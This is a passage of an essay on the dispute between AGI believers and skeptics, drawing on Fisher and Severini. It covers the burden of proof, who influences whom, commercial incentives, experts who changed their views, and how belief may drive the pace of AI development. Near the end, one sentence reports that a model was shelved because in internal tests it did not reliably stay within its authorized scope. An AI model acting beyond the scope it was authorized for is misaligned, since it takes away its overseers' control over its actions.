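"Strong" therefore means more certain for believers and less willing to forecast for skeptics. This puts Searle, who claimed to have shown that running a program could never produce understanding, in the same group as Acemoglu, who declined to forecast that far ahead. Boden also fits poorly, because Fisher and Severini count her as a strong skeptic even though she made a long-range forecast that AI "probably won't" equal human intelligence.

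### Three questions and a burden

Fisher and Severini find three questions beneath the dispute:

1. Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and would we recognise one?
2. How far ahead can anyone predict technology?
3. Will progress accelerate, continue steadily or stall?

Skeptics doubt that test scores are enough to identify intelligence, since computers have long beaten people at calculation. An intelligent system also has to pick out what matters in a situation without checking an endless list of facts, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. Believers also look for historical patterns that go back to the first humans or even the Big Bang, while most social scientists study much shorter periods and distrust anything longer. The two groups use such different methods and terms that neither can easily check the other's work.

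For the third question, Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up further progress. If researchers run into twelve new bottlenecks for every ten they clear, the backlog grows and progress eventually stagnates. If they run into ten, progress stays steady. If they run into eight, each success makes the next one easier, and the result is a Singularity.

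They say that science can't prove an answer to any of these questions. This seems too strong for the third. Although their estimates are rough, Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure which of the three worlds we live in by estimating how much AI speeds up AI research.

Fisher and Severini conclude that believers carry the heavier burden of proof, because they need a favorable answer to all three questions. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable also has to be certain of all three answers.

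They are right about inevitability, but their conclusion is a much weaker objection to someone who claims only a probability, as they partly concede. Suppose she gives the three favorable answers chances of 90, 70 and 50 percent, each assuming the ones before it. Her chance of AGI is then just over 30 percent, and she has only three moderate numbers to defend. A skeptic who accepts the same three steps but puts the chance below 1 percent must think at least one of them is less than 22 percent likely, since three larger numbers would multiply to more than 1 percent, and he has to say which one and why.

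Believers also don't need all three answers, since the claim that a Singularity will happen eventually doesn't require exponential growth. The limits of prediction affect what people can know about the future, not what will happen. They also apply to both camps, since "not by 2100" is a forecast 74 years ahead. The burden that Fisher and Severini describe falls on Kurzweil, who uses very long trends to predict an early date, but not on every believer.

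The first question doesn't divide the camps neatly either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that AGI is of course possible in principle, and that he would never have started working on AI if he didn't believe so. But he thinks it is much further away than most pundits suppose, and that people may not be smart enough to build it.

### Who talks to whom

Believers have long learned from one another. Open Philanthropy (2016) examined a collection of AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from people who read and meet one another aren't independent, so fifty of them may be little better evidence than five. Fisher and Severini suspect that the expert surveys Bostrom used in 2014 had the same problem. He relied on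 them after rejecting Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments, but many of the experts had probably absorbed those arguments already.

People also use vocabulary to tell who belongs. In August 2022 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "AGI" felt like a shibboleth, a word that identifies members of a group. *A note on AGI as concept* (2022) quotes him and adds that "the Singularity" is another. Doubters also feel pressure to fit in. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI glitches describes policy discussions in which people who raise doubts apologise for sounding like skeptics and insist that they aren't.

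Skepticism has been more respectable in universities. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defended Kurzweil against a critic but observed that "the vast majority of academic and industry AI researchers" were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's outlook. Fisher and Severini cite this as evidence of an academic bias against long-range thinking. But Goertzel's remark covers industry as well as universities, so doubt was normal in both in 2007. The companies have changed since then. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that scientists and engineers at the big technology firms pursue AGI as an entirely serious goal, while people in policy often treat it as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy.

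Many researchers outside those firms remain unconvinced. Goforth's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?* reproduces a New York Times report on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents said that today's methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. But "unlikely" could still mean a 10 or 20 percent chance, and the answer doesn't cover methods not yet invented.

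Fisher and Severini partly blame academics like themselves. Historians, philosophers and social scientists mostly dismissed the subject, so enthusiasts developed their theories without hostile reviewers and in a vocabulary of their own. The resulting theories gave academics further reason to dismiss the subject.

### What each side stands to gain

A company raising money to build AGI benefits if investors think AGI is near. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the story of a coming superintelligence has very little to do with scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power". He finds it suspicious that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems. Marc Andreessen, an investor enthusiastic about AI, has accused some executives of warning about it because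 regulation would protect them from new competitors.

Companies can also profit from doubt. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicized skepticism, which has other aims. His main example was the tobacco industry, which since the 1950s had resisted regulation by insisting that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. AI companies could do the same with superintelligence, and Baum thought the tactic might work even better for them. Many of the people who know the technology best would build it themselves, so they have a reason to oppose restrictions. Companies could already quote plenty of sincere skeptics. Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet, so the uncertainty would last. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

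Baum described another motive, to protect the reputation of AI research. Early researchers made grand promises and failed to keep them. After the critical Lighthill report of 1973, the British Science Research Council slashed its support for the field. Researchers who play down superintelligence today may be trying to avoid another such disappointment.

In 2018 Baum saw hints of politicized skepticism but nothing on the scale of the tobacco campaign. He also thought companies might prefer to express concern, to avoid regulation by looking responsible. The leading laboratories have mostly expressed concern since then, whatever their reasons.

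Skeptical arguments now appear in policy fights. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* answers a call for a treaty to ban superintelligence by comparing the fear to a science-fiction trope, though it accepts that advanced AI needs regulation. Several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create a superintelligence. Being useful to one side does not by itself make either argument politicized in Baum's sense.

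If a company has a motive to announce that AGI is close, and would do so whether or not it was, the announcement could still be true, but it isn't evidence. We have to look at what the company's systems can do.

### People who changed their minds

If loyalty and money explained everything, evidence would never change anyone's mind. It has changed several, and Aaronson is only one of them.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made today's neural networks possible, left Google in May 2023 because of his fears about AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One reason, he told MIT Technology Review, was that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, even though large language models have at most about a trillion connections and a human brain has 100 trillion. He thought its method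 of learning might therefore be better than the brain's. According to WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he believes these systems understand and reason just as we do. But 30 to 50 years from 2023 is 2053 to 2073, so he may already have expected such machines before 2100, and he seems to have changed his estimate of the date more than his camp.

Douglas Hofstadter's views changed more. He once doubted that the Singularity would happen "in the next couple of centuries", according to *AGI skepticism*. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said that AI's accelerating progress had surprised him, and that AI might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He called the prospect terrifying and said he hated it, so wishful thinking can't explain his change of mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that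 he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, although he had publicly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3. He remained critical of chatbots, and The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his view that it is "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities.

A more recent case is Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*. As a journalist in 2015, he complained that worries about a technology that didn't exist were distracting a charitable movement from the world's poor. He now says he was extremely wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he was prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism. He also cites believers' successful predictions, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast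 of $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion.

That is a good forecast about money, but only indirect evidence about AGI. Matthews also now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so his interests have changed along with his opinion. He still doubts that AI-directed robot factories will appear in the desert soon, but he now listens to such predictions instead of dismissing them.

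Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that the burden of proof has shifted to the sceptics. He says people who want to see clear trends before believing in human-level AI now can, above all in AI revenue. In his view, revenue growth would have to slow dramatically for human-level AI to be very far away, and people who expect such a slowdown should explain why. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter, replied that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it.

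Both camps have a point. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, 24 times the output of the world economy, so growth will certainly slow, but we can't tell from the past three years how quickly. At a steady 80 percent a year, revenue would still reach about a tenth of today's world output in ten years. If the growth rate instead halved each time revenue doubled, as it has at some fast-growing software companies, revenue would rise in a straight line and stay below 1 percent of today's world output over the same period.

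Another commenter, Ben West, credited skeptics with having mostly changed their views, or at least with claiming that they never believed in long timelines. If he is right, the camps can outlast their original positions, because people revise their predicted dates but still identify with the same camp.

The people described here all moved toward the believers. Moves toward skepticism are harder to notice, because a believer whose predicted date passes can name a later one and remain a believer.

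### Beliefs that affect the outcome

Vinge argued that competition would drive people to build superhuman machines. Fisher and Severini add that this competition depends on belief. A government or company that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong motive to build it before its rivals do. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

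Even people who feared AI have helped to build it. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj gives the example of Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who helped invent a way of training language models on human feedback. They meant it as a safety technique, but it turned out to be essential for making chatbots useful.

Belief can only speed up something that is feasible. Alchemists had rich patrons for centuries and never turned lead into gold. But if AGI is feasible, the effect could be large. If belief attracted enough money and talent to double a constant yearly chance of 1 percent, the chance of AGI by 2100 would rise from 52 to 78 percent. Doubt can slow progress. The Lighthill report led to cuts in research, which would have delayed AGI if it was achievable.

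In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Vinge had predicted this behavior. But the leaders of the laboratories also began asking to slow down that year. On 12 September, Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

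Others disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Leaders who ask for a slower pace must think that people can choose the pace, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's use of the word "unstoppable" in 2021. But the only commitment Anthropic made on its own concerned the evaluators. It left the pace to coordination with its rivals, so the appeal also supports Fisher and Severini's account of competition. OpenAI's actions are better evidence that a company can, to some extent, slow down on its own. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.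 Delaying a product costs money, so it is harder to dismiss as publicity than an essay.

A successful slowdown would make the dispute even harder to settle. If AGI did not arrive by the dates believers had predicted, believers could say the slowdown had worked, and skeptics could say AGI had never been coming.
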